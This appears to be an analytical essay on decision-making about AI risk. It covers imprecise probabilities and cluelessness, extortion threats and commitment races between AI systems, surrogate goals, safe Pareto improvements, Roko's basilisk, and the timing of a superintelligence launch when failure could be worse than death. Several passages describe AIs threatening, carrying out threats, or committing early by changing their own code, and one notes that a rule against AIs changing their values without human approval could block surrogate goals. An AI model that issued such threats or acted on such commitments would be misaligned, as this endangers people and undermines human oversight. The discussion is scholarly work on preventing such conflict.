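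A stricter rule, E-admissibility, allows an option only if it is best under at least one admissible probability. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains that every option that passes this test also passes maximality, but an option can pass maximality and fail this test. Suppose the donor could split the money evenly between the two kinds of work, at a small cost in overheads. Whatever the probability, the split is worse than the better project, so E-admissibility rejects it. Maximality allows it because neither project beats it across the whole range. *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) notes that both rules reduce to maximising expected utility when there is only one admissible probability.

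The worst-case rule picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest, which here is s-risk work. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) compares the rule to a game against nature, in which nature chooses the probabilities that hurt the player most. The rule is less extreme than maximin because it still takes probabilities into account.

The Hurwicz rule ranks options by a weighted average of their best and worst cases. With equal weights, s-risk work also ranks first under this rule. Extinction work has the higher best case, but it ranks first only if the best case gets more than 99% of the weight.

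These verdicts depend on the assumption that s-risk work is certain to help. But teaching an AI to care about suffering might make a near miss worse. If the donor's project could lower g by as much as it might raise it, the project's value would range from −0.909 to +0.909. The worst-case rule would then favour doing nothing, and maximality would allow all three options.

All these rules are sensitive to where the range ends. If b could be as high as 100 and the lowest admissible g were 0.990, survival would be worth −0.01 in the worst case, and maximality would allow the donor to do nothing even if extinction work were the only alternative. If the lowest g were 0.991, survival would be worth at least +0.09, and maximality would require extinction work. It's hard to believe anyone's evidence could justify one cutoff over the other. *defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, a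 forum essay, objects to maximality because probabilities shade gradually from plausible to implausible, so the most extreme ones, which often determine the verdict, are also the most arbitrary to include.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. Greaves distinguishes two kinds in *Cluelessness* (2016), and doesn't consider the first, simple cluelessness, a problem. For example, helping an old lady across the road slightly changes when she and other people arrive at places, which eventually changes which children are born. Those children's lives will probably matter far more than the help did. Their good and bad effects won't cancel out exactly, since the sum of many random steps tends to drift away from zero. But for every story in which helping leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does, so the unforeseeable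 effects add nothing to the difference in expected value.

Complex cluelessness arises when there are reasons to expect one action to have better long-term effects, different reasons to expect the other to, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bednets. Saving children's lives affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't mirror images, so nothing justifies giving them equal weight. The same is true of humanity's survival, where the argument from good intentions and the record of factory farming are different kinds of evidence. (*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.)

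Greaves considers what imprecise probabilities imply for such choices. Under maximality, which she calls the liberal criterion, the donor may choose either kind of work. She objects that this makes the choice too much like that of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved because it couldn't choose between two equally good options. Many people feel uneasy about these choices, though they don't usually feel uneasy about a tie. A small bonus would also be enough to break a tie, but adding 0.1 to the value of extinction work would only change its range to −9.0 to +1.098, so maximality would still allow both kinds of work.

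A restrictive criterion allows an option only if no alternative does better on any admissible probability. In the example, it forbids all three options. Greaves finds a third criterion more promising, under which it is indeterminate whether either kind of work is permissible. But she points out that choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people make these decisions without paralysis. The unease may therefore be a poor guide to what rationality requires.

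Mogensen (2019) argues in *Maximal cluelessness* that maximality conflicts with many of the priorities that effective altruists recommend. One of his examples compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bednets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the comparison with invented numbers. The bednets are worth 10 to one child and the wish is worth 1 to another. Future generations get −100 if resources run out and +50 if they don't. If the probability that resources run out is 0.3 after the wish and anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 after the bednets, the expected value of the wish is 6 and that of the bednets is between −60 and +15. Maximality allows either donation because neither has the higher expected value across the whole range.

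Mogensen argues that no compelling decision theory supports the usual priorities while taking the long term and the depth of our uncertainty seriously, though he doesn't conclude that those priorities are wrong. For someone who accepts maximality and the ranges above, the size of the stakes makes neither extinction work nor s-risk work obligatory, and they can choose between them on other grounds, such as their own skills.

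### Outcomes nobody has conceived

The ranges so far cover only futures that someone has thought of. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), DiGiovanni argues that many relevant futures haven't occurred to anyone, or have been imagined only in the vaguest terms. Ordinary expected value leaves them out, and he doubts that people's intuitions can account for them precisely enough. He therefore proposes a model of "unawareness-inclusive expected value", which covers the missing possibilities, and argues that we can't use it to rank one strategy above another.

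A common way to represent unawareness is a catchall, a single possibility that stands for everything one hasn't thought of. Suppose survival has an average value of +0.5 across the futures someone can describe, and the catchall has a probability of 10%. If the catchall's average value could be anywhere from −10 to +10, the expected value of survival ranges from 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.55 to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = +1.45, so even a 10% catchall can make the sign unclear.

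The total is 0.45 if the catchall is worth zero on average, which assumes that unknown good futures and unknown bad ones are equally likely. This assumption treats unawareness as simple cluelessness, but new considerations have often changed the apparent value of a project, as near misses did for some alignment research. Kollin and colleagues cite other ways good intentions might backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, and research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone build a bioweapon.

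DiGiovanni's argument applies to s-risk work as much as to extinction work. Its general conclusion, quoted in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, is that impartial concern for consequences never justifies preferring one action to another. That dialogue uses hypothetical cases to argue that the most radical readings of this conclusion are implausible. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* objects to a different step. To justify a preference, DiGiovanni requires a reason to expect that an ideal evaluator, who could add up all the consequences, would share it. The essay points out that this reason could be indirect, so nobody needs to first list the consequences they are unaware of. This is a fair point, but the indirect evidence would still have to be strong enough to outweigh those unknown consequences, and there is little feedback about which projects improve the distant future.

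### Setting aside what one is clueless about

Kollin and colleagues propose bracketing as a way to choose despite this: one sets aside the effects one is clueless about and decides on the rest. In the donation example, nobody can tell which charity is better for future generations. If one sets aside the effects on those generations, the bednets are ahead by 10 to 1.

The simplest version, bottom-up bracketing, considers beneficiaries one at a time and drops each one for whom it is unclear which option is better. This can lead it to choose an option that is certain to give less in total. In one example, three people get a total of 11 under the first option and 20 under the second, whatever happens. But an event of unknown probability determines how the second and third people share most of the benefits, so it is unclear which option is better for either of them. Bottom-up bracketing drops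 them both and picks the first option, because that option gives the remaining person 1 instead of 0.

Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer top-down bracketing, which uses the largest groups of beneficiaries for which one option is clearly better for the group as a whole. If the same option is better for all of those groups, top-down bracketing recommends it. Here the largest group is all three people, so it recommends the second option.

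But top-down bracketing can rank options in a circle. In the next example, the second person's benefit depends on an event whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Option | First person | Second person if the event happens | Second person if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

A beats B and B beats C, because in both comparisons it is unclear which option is better for the second person, so the ranking depends on which is better for the first. But C beats A, because C has the higher total whether or not the event happens. Someone who followed these rankings one trade at a time could start with A and end up with a slightly worse version of it. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by comparing whole plans in advance and excluding any whose result is clearly worse than that of another workable plan. They acknowledge that their method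 may give too little weight to gathering information that would end the cluelessness.

They also argue that bracketing favours helping people in the near future. Applied to the AI wager, it might favour extinction work, which could save everyone now alive, over s-risk work, whose benefits are almost all in the distant future. But this depends on what one brackets. If one brackets regions of space and time, a distant region could contain either a good future or a bad one, so bracketing sets the far future aside. If one brackets individuals, and never existing counts as zero, then survival is clearly better for those who would live only in the good future and clearly worse for those who would live only in the bad one. One largest group of individuals then favours preventing extinction and another opposes it, so bracketing gives no verdict. Kollin and colleagues suggest that regions may suit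 the problem better, but a region of space cannot suffer.

### The case for settling on a best guess

The opposing view is that a rational person always has a single probability for any claim, however weak the evidence. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) defends this view with a pair of bets. Bet A loses $10 if a given claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5.

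Suppose someone's probability for the claim runs from 0.2 to 0.8. Each bet is then worth between −$5 and +$10 to them. If they judge the bets separately, maximality allows them to refuse both and the worst-case rule requires it, so they can miss out on a guaranteed $5. Someone who maximises expected value with a single probability would always take at least one bet, because bet A is worth taking if that probability is below 0.6 and bet B is worth taking if it is above 0.4. A donor could make a similar mistake by rejecting two projects separately when funding both would do good on every admissible probability.

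Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga assumes too much about rational choice over time, and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Someone who knows that both bets are coming can compare plans and rule out refusing both, because taking both is better. Whether they may refuse the second bet then depends on what they did with the first, even though the first is over, but this seems a minor drawback. Even if Elga is right, his argument shows only that people should have some precise probability, not whether that probability should make survival good or bad.

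In a 2021 passage that Kollin and colleagues quote, Greaves and MacAskill accept that probabilities might be imprecise but doubt that the range is wide enough to undermine the case for focusing on the long term. They don't think any reasonable range includes the possibility that work on AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues call this overconfident. The claim also doesn't settle the sign of the AI wager, because a project could be very effective at preventing extinction and still do harm if g is low enough and b is high enough.

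A donor who acts on a best guess always gets an answer. At g = 0.99 and b = 10, extinction work is worth 0.89 and s-risk work 0.10, in the units of the table. At g = 0.95 and b = 50, extinction work is worth −1.55 and s-risk work 0.46. Two people with the same evidence could therefore choose opposite careers while both maximise expected value.

*Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) interprets cluelessness as having a fragile best guess, which further evidence or thought could easily change. On this interpretation, research can be worth more than either kind of work. If the donor thinks the two pairs of numbers are equally likely, s-risk work is the better choice and is worth about 0.28 on average. If research could first show which pair is right, the donor could choose extinction work in one case and s-risk work in the other, for an average of about 0.67. The research would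 be worth funding if it cost less than the difference, about 0.4. However, nobody knows how to do research that would settle g and b this decisively.

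## Threats, and why fear of the worst outcome can be exploited

In the wagers considered so far, chance determines the outcome, whereas a threat involves another agent whose choice depends on how the target responds. Threats are one way that suffering could be caused deliberately, and they work best on those who most want to prevent that suffering.

### The threat game

A threatener demands something that would cost the target c, and says it will otherwise cause a harm the target values at −D. Let q be the probability that it would follow through if the target refused. Conceding costs c, assuming the threatener keeps its side of the deal, and refusing costs q × D on average. A target who minimises expected loss therefore concedes if

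q × D > c.

If c is 1 and D is 10, the target concedes only if q is above 0.1. If D is 1,000,000 instead, a q above one in a million is enough. The same inequality implies that a threatener can extract at most qD. At q = 0.01, that is 0.1 when D is 10 and 10,000 when D is 1,000,000.

D measures how much the target cares about the harm, which need not happen to the target. For example, someone might threaten to create a vast number of suffering digital minds. If one target considers this a thousand times as bad as another does, and they value everything else alike, the first will give up a thousand times as much to prevent it. A threatener who can choose between them will pick the one who cares more. An AI built to prevent suffering above all else could be an especially attractive target.

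Pascal's mugging raises the question of how to treat incredible claims, but credible threats are also a problem, because the way a target responds affects how many it receives. Suppose a reputation for conceding attracts five threats and a reputation for refusing attracts one. Each concession means a loss of c = 1, and each refused threat has a probability q = 0.2 of being carried out, with a loss of D. If D is 10, the expected loss from refusing a threat is 2, so conceding looks better each time. But conceding to all five means a loss of 5, so refusing is the better policy. If D is 1,000,000, the expected loss from refusing a threat is 200,000. Refusing is then the better policy only if it reduces the expected number of threats from five to less than 1/40,000.

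### Why a capable AI might follow through

Carrying out a threat usually harms the threatener too, so both sides would do better to reach a deal, as very capable AIs might be expected to do. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out a research agenda for preventing conflict between AI systems powerful enough to transform society. It draws partly on game theory and international relations, where researchers have long studied why states fight wars when a settlement would leave both better off.

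One reason is private information. Suppose a threatener is certain to follow through but can't prove it, so targets put q at 0.1. If c is 1, targets with a D of 100 concede and targets with a D of 5 refuse. The threatener can't tell them apart, but nine in ten have a D of 100. If it gains what they give up, concessions bring it an average of 0.9 per threat. One threat in ten ends in the harm, but making threats still benefits the threatener if it loses less than 9 each time it follows through.

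A settlement can also fail because one side doesn't trust the other to keep it. A state that expects its rival to become much stronger may prefer to fight now, since the rival could break the agreement later. AIs whose power grows at different speeds could face the same problem.

Reputation can make it worthwhile to carry out a threat. If a threatener loses 5 by doing so but persuades ten later targets to give up 1 each, the threatener comes out ahead. Targets have a reputation to protect too, and may refuse a demand to discourage others from making one. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) thinks this usually keeps bullying in check among people, because the stakes are low enough to make resistance worthwhile. He suggests it might work less well among AIs, because they could make more devastating threats, some would be hard to retaliate against, and an AI might not expect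 to meet other powerful agents who would exploit a show of weakness.

### Commitment races

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other must swerve or crash. But if both drivers throw out their wheels before either sees what the other has done, they crash.

Kokotajlo argues that this problem could be general among agents who choose only by expected consequences. Such agents give in to commitments they have learned about, so each has a reason to commit before learning of the others' commitments. Who commits first, in this sense, depends on what each agent knows when it commits, so two AIs that have never met could race without acting at the same time. An AI might be able to make such a commitment just by changing its own code.

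In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One objects to demands above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. To take an invented case, suppose the best available deals lie on a straight line from gains of 0 and 10 to gains of 10 and 5. The Nash solution gives the two AIs 10 and 5, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them about 6.7 each. If the AI that would get 10 insists on it, the other sees this as bullying and they go to war, although each thinks it is being reasonable.

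*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives a simpler case. Two AIs each program a successor to demand 60% of some resource, and each discovers the other's commitment only after making its own. Each could add a clause that withdraws its demand if the other's demand is incompatible. But an AI that expected its rival to back down would have a reason to demand more, so both might leave the clause out.

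Kokotajlo thinks the advantage of committing early could make even an intelligent AI that sees the danger commit sooner than is wise, though he accepts that it would have a motive to learn more first. He isn't certain that this is a big problem, and he gives no estimate of how often such races would end badly. A commitment also influences others only if they can detect it and believe it. If nobody can verify it, the AI takes on the full risk of a crash and gains no advantage, so the pressure to commit early depends on how transparent AIs are to one another.

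### Refusing to give in

A target could adopt a publicly known policy of never conceding. A threatener who believed this would expect to gain nothing from a threat. Threats may not benefit the threatener even if targets sometimes concede. If a threatener gains 1 from each concession and loses 3 each time it carries out a threat after a refusal, and it always does so, it comes out ahead on average only if targets concede more than three quarters of the time.

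However, this policy deters only threateners who learn of it and believe it before they commit themselves. It does not deter someone who wants to cause the harm anyway. The target must also be able to distinguish threats from legitimate bargaining, which can be hard, as the example of the two AIs with different ideas of fairness shows.

Baumann (2017) describes a further risk in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. A policy that makes threats less profitable could give threateners a reason to punish those who adopt it, to discourage others. The punishment would fall on whatever the target cared about originally. Baumann doesn't consider this risk decisive and thinks a strong commitment to refuse might still be valuable. Such a commitment is most dangerous for a target with a very large D, since even a rare failure could do more harm than all the concessions it prevented. That target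 may also have the most trouble convincing others that it would refuse.

### Surrogate goals

Surrogate goals redirect threats towards something harmless. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Baumann, who named it the following year, explains it with Alice and Bob. Alice wants money but cares even more about survival, so Bob can demand money by threatening to kill her. She therefore changes her goals so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob now threatens to make the sphere instead. If Alice refuses to pay and he carries out the threat, she is horrified but still alive.

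Alice should respond to threats against her surrogate goal just as she responded to threats against her original goals. Suppose Alice is an AI that faces 100 threats, and she loses c = 1 each time she concedes and D = 1,000 each time a threat is carried out. If she concedes to 95 and suffers the harm in the other five, she loses 95 + 5,000 = 5,095. With a surrogate goal that works perfectly, she still loses 95 in concessions, but the five executed threats do no harm by her original values. Bob is no worse off than before, so he has no new reason to punish her.

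The surrogate goal has to be unrelated to the original one. If Alice chose "prevent murder" as her surrogate goal, Bob could violate both goals by killing her. Even if she chose an unrelated goal, such as preventing the creation of a platinum sphere, Bob might threaten both to kill her and to make the sphere, to increase the pressure. To avoid this combined threat, Baumann suggests making the harm grow with the size of the sphere, so that Bob can increase the pressure by threatening to make a larger one instead.

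Bob also has to believe that Alice cares about preventing platinum spheres. If he judges people's goals by their behaviour, he will see that she avoids danger every day but never does anything about the spheres. She could convince him by devoting resources to preventing them, but that would interfere with her other goals. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann hopes that AI developers could avoid this conflict by making their systems' goals transparent.

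Surrogate goals can also fail because of private information. Alice may think a threat involving the sphere is easier for Bob to carry out, while Bob knows he can't get any platinum and so threatens her life after all. She could choose a surrogate goal that is much easier to threaten, which would leave more room for error but also make extortion more attractive. The problem gets harder with many potential targets. If Alice's relatives all want her to live but each adopts a different surrogate goal, a death threat still puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat involving the sphere puts pressure only on her.

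Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently proposed a similar idea, objected that a surrogate goal isn't stable. Once Alice truly cares about spheres, she has a reason to protect them from threats by adopting another surrogate goal. Baumann thinks she could prevent this by also wanting to keep her new goals unchanged.

A surrogate goal might also limit the harm from an error that reversed all of an AI's goals, as in Tomasik's SignFlip. If the AI's strongest aim was to prevent platinum spheres, the error would make it fill space with platinum spheres instead of misery. For this to work, every additional sphere would have to matter more to the AI than anything else it could do with the same resources. If it cared about only one sphere, then after the reversal it would make that sphere and spend the rest of its resources on misery.

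### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off as they would have been without it, no matter how they would have bargained.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand it. By default, both countries send armies, and if both demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. The parliaments can instead agree to send only their leaders, while rewarding the representatives as though a clash between leaders were as bad as a war. The payoffs in the table are invented, and Aliceland's comes first in each pair.

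| Choice | Countries' payoffs with armies | Representatives' rewards without armies | Countries' payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −10, −10 | −10, −10 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same rewards as before, so they should make the same choices. If those choices would have led to war, they now lead to a harmless clash, and each country gets 1 instead of −10. Otherwise nothing changes. The parliaments don't have to agree on who deserves the desert or estimate the chance of war. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the approach to people outside a dispute, such as those who design the rules of a negotiation.

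Each parliament's instruction must apply only if the other gives the same one, since otherwise a country could send its army against an undefended neighbour. The representatives must also treat the two games alike. If Bobbesia's representative knew that a clash was now harmless and demanded the desert more often, Aliceland could end up with 0 instead of 1.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask whether self-interested parties would choose to take part. They consider computer programs that can read each other's code before acting. In their example, two AI assistants choose one of three times for a meeting between their clients. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first client and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, there is no meeting and both clients get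 0. This happens when each assistant insists on its own client's favourite slot because it expects the other to yield.

The proposed solution is a program that first works out what would happen if both sides bargained as usual. If the result would be wasteful and the other program offers the same alternative, such as slot 3, both switch to it. Each client then gets 1, the same as by giving in completely, so offering the alternative doesn't reward an opponent for holding out. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, given certain beliefs about the other side, each player does at least as well by being willing to fall back to this level. The main assumption is that nobody will bargain harder against a program merely because it is willing to renegotiate.

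That assumption could fail. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists three reasons an agent might stay out of such an arrangement: the other side might raise its demands, staying out might signal aggressiveness, or the two might insist on different improvements and so recreate the original dispute. Higher demands are a form of moral hazard, like careless driving by someone with good insurance. An AI that would have asked for 50% might ask for 60% because it expects any failure to do little harm, making real conflict more likely with a rival that hasn't joined the arrangement.

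DiGiovanni also warns that developers could rule out these arrangements by accident. For example, under the seemingly sensible rule that an AI may not change its values without human approval, an AI could not adopt a surrogate goal after a war that killed everyone. He expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, though not with overwhelming probability, and thinks the stakes justify trying to make this more likely.

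One version has the parties simulate a war and accept the result instead of fighting. A simulation detailed enough to contain beings who suffer could reproduce some of the harm it was meant to prevent. The method in general does little against an agent that values the other side's suffering for its own sake, because that agent would prefer an outcome with more suffering.

### Roko's basilisk

In 2010 Roko, a user of the forum LessWrong, described a threat from an AI that doesn't exist yet. A future superintelligence might punish people who knew it was possible but didn't help build it, perhaps by torturing simulated copies of them. People who foresaw this would help out of fear, so the AI would exist sooner. Yudkowsky, the site's founder, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years, which helped make it famous.

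Roko's basilisk is a wager built on the threat that an AI will torture people who refused to help build it. Here c is what a person gives up by devoting money or a career to building the AI, D is how bad the torture would be, and q is the chance of suffering it after refusing. If D is large enough, even a tiny q seems to justify complying, but the inequality assumes that complying prevents the torture, and there is no good reason to believe that here.

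By the time the AI exists, people have already helped or failed to help. Torturing them would use resources without changing what they did. The AI could have a reason to do it only if its decision to punish somehow influenced them in the past, but people can't read the code of a system that nobody has designed yet. They fear the punishment they imagine, and they would fear it just as much if the real AI never punished anyone.

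Some decision theorists think agents can bargain without communicating if they predict each other accurately enough. Kokotajlo suggests this could make commitment races between AIs more intense. A superintelligence might predict a person very well, but the person can't predict in any detail which superintelligence will exist or what it will do, so the two would not predict each other accurately.

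Refusal is also much safer here than with an ordinary threat. Refusal usually fails when the threatener has already committed to carrying out the threat or doubts the target's resolve, but here nobody has made a threat. On Kokotajlo's account, an agent that cares only about consequences threatens a victim insofar as it thinks the victim might give in. Only people who would comply therefore give the basilisk a reason to threaten them.

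Complying with the threat could also make the outcome worse, because it would help to build an AI that tortures people. If everyone ignored the argument, nobody would build such an AI out of fear. A different AI might punish people who helped its rival, and nothing in the argument shows that this is less likely than punishment for refusing to help. A cruel AI might also torture people regardless of what they had done, in which case helping to build it would protect no one.

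## When to launch superintelligence if failure can be worse than death

Someone who cares only about people alive today still faces a wager on AI, because superintelligence might save those people from dying of old age or kill them much sooner. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when such a person should want it launched. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

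Bostrom leaves the impartial case about future generations for later work. He also considers only "mundane" matters, which most educated people would not find outlandish, and sets aside "arcane" ones such as aliens, simulations, trade between superintelligences and the moral status of digital minds.

### The 97% threshold

Suppose the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With it, Bostrom assumes that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that an immediate launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

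(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so x must be below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

This treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as valuable as 40. Bostrom doubts that most people see it that way, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He therefore also uses a curve from health economics in which each extra year adds less value. In his middle estimate, the value of n years is proportional to n^0.74. Using this curve in the simple choice lowers the threshold only to about 93%.

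### How long to wait

The choice is not only between launching now and never launching. Safety research could reduce the danger while people wait, but some of them would die before the launch. If the risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, it is p(t) = p₀e^(−rt) after t years. Life expectancy is then

40(1 − e^(−t/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−t/40) × (1 − p(t)).

The first term is the time an average person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to

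(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch.

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 18.6%. At that point, waiting another year would lower both the risk and people's chance of reaching a successful launch by about two percentage points. With an initial risk of 50%, the best delay is about 9.4 years. That delay raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, even though a fifth of the people now alive die before launch. The best delay is eight months if the initial risk is 20%, and about 15 years if it is 95%.

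The speed of safety progress has a less obvious effect. Bostrom's formula gives these results for an initial risk of 50%:

| Yearly cut in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The longest delays are justified when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur while we wait. If it is very fast, researchers soon finish most of the useful work.

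Bostrom then changes how much future years count. With an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, discounting the future by 3% a year lengthens the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because the distant centuries that success would bring matter less. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, the best delay falls to 6.7 years, and if it is ten times as good, to 4.1. Even if it were infinitely good, waiting 3.6 years would be justified, because launching sooner would lower the chance of getting it. Giving extra years less and less value makes people more cautious, and with his middle estimate the 6.7-year delay becomes 8.4 years.

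More detailed versions separate the time before AGI exists from a pause between its creation and its full deployment. Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive just after AGI arrives, when researchers can study the actual system and use it in their work. Progress would then slow as the easy problems ran out. In many of his scenarios the best plan, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years.

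Bostrom also considers a developer who doesn't know the risk but can test for it. A more dangerous system is more likely to fail a test, so repeated passes justify an early launch and repeated failures justify a longer wait. The developer therefore needs a policy for responding to evidence rather than a fixed launch date. Bostrom warns that tests help only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

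### The missing outcome

Bostrom doesn't model any outcome worse than death in the paper. He gives life a positive quality both before and after the launch, so the worst result is losing all one's remaining years. His list of arcane matters includes the moral status of digital minds, which many s-risks involve, but not s-risks themselves.

The omission matters most in his remarks on misaligned AI. Bostrom notes that such an AI might not kill everyone, and concludes that the highest tolerable probability of misalignment could exceed 97% and plausibly reach 100%. This reasoning counts survival under a misaligned AI as a benefit. But people who survive under an AI that doesn't share their values, or under rulers who control one, could suffer a fate worse than death.

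Several readers made this objection. One argued that powerful people might align AI to themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Another replied that servitude would have no economic purpose once machines did everything better, and imagined a selfish ruler providing a luxurious utopia for citizens brainwashed into gratitude. A third thought Bostrom had deliberately excluded s-risks as arcane, but suggested that ordinary voters could easily understand the danger if someone described it as their political enemies winning forever.

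Fates worse than death already occur, so they are hard to dismiss as exotic. The medicine that Bostrom expects would also make them worse. If doctors could keep a healthy person alive for 1,400 years, a torturer could use the same treatments to keep a victim alive.

### Adding a fate worse than death

Bostrom's paper doesn't include the following extension, but it uses his life expectancies. Let x again be the chance that an immediate launch kills everyone, and let y be the chance that it leads to a life s times as bad as normal life is good, lasting L years. (This s is unrelated to the chance of survival in the three-outcome model.) Launching then raises expected welfare if

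(1 − x − y) × 1,400 − y × s × L > 40.

The badness ratio for an existing person, b, is sL/1,400. Rearranging the formula gives

x < 0.971 − y(1 + b),

so each percentage point of y reduces the acceptable risk of death by 1 + b percentage points.

| s | L | b | Effect on an immediate launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 1 | With no risk of death, y must be below 48.6% |
| 10 | 1,400 | 10 | A y of 5% lowers the acceptable x to about 42% |
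| 10 | 14,000 | 100 | A y above about 1% rules out launching at any x |

The values of s, L and y are illustrative, and nobody has good evidence for any of them. But b reaches 100 here without digital minds, space settlement or a special moral priority for suffering. It requires only that a few existing people suffer badly enough for long enough in a thousand-year prison, or that everyone faces a small chance of this.

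Like x, y can stand for a share of the population rather than a probability. A launch that was certain to give some people 1,400 good years and everyone else 1,400 equally bad years would lower average welfare if more than 48.6% of people got the bad years. With a b of 100, that threshold would fall to about 1%.

The extra outcome also weakens one of Bostrom's arguments for speed. He points out that old and sick people have less to lose from a failed launch, so giving priority to the worst off favours launching sooner. This holds if failure means death, but someone with five years to live could lose as much as anyone else by being kept alive in misery. In the last row of the table, replacing the 40 remaining years with five raises the highest acceptable y only from 0.96% to 0.99%.

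### What waiting does to the worst outcome

If safety work reduces x and y at the same rate, the formula for the best delay still holds, with x + y(1 + b) in place of the initial risk p₀. With an initial x of 20%, an initial y of 5% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best delay is 2.8 years if b is 0, which treats the 5% as more risk of death. The best delay rises to about 13 years if b is 10 and about 32 years if b is 100.

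But y may not fall at the same rate as x. The measures that stop an AI from killing people could also make a near miss more likely. If b were 10, research that reduced x by five percentage points would do net harm if it raised y by half a point. If b were 100 and y stayed above about 1% however long people waited, it would be better never to launch.

Waiting can also end badly. A war could bring a cruel regime to power, or a less careful developer could launch first. If z is the chance of the same terrible life without a launch, the right-hand side of the condition becomes

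(1 − z) × 40 − z × s × L.

If b is 100 and y is 2%, launching is ruled out when z is zero. When z is 1.5%, launching is better for any x below about 45%, because most of the danger exists whether or not superintelligence is launched. The difference between y and z matters most, so evidence that superintelligence could be used for oppression isn't enough to show that waiting is safer.

### Consent and the limits of the model

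In the essay *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom, a mathematician who has long written about AI risk, calls the conclusion reckless. He thinks Bostrom has deliberately left himself a way to disown it, by saying that it only follows from a view he chose to examine. Haggstrom also objects that the model counts people's well-being but hardly any of their other preferences. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, or even 1%.

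Haggstrom's own condition is that a solid majority of the world's population give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He doesn't require everyone's agreement because that would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent.

This condition is harder to meet if a fate worse than death is possible. A person who agrees to surgery with a 20% risk of death has not agreed to a 1% risk of centuries of torture, and some people who would accept the first risk would surely refuse the second. So a vote based only on the risk of extinction would not be informed if there were also a risk of something worse.

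Bostrom answered similar criticism in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He thinks the person-affecting view is worth studying separately because it may be one component of a more plausible view, though he does not think it is correct, all things considered. He said of the surgery analogy that a patient makes the final decision but can still benefit from an analysis of the trade-offs. He also expects that the processes that actually decide the matter will be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate.

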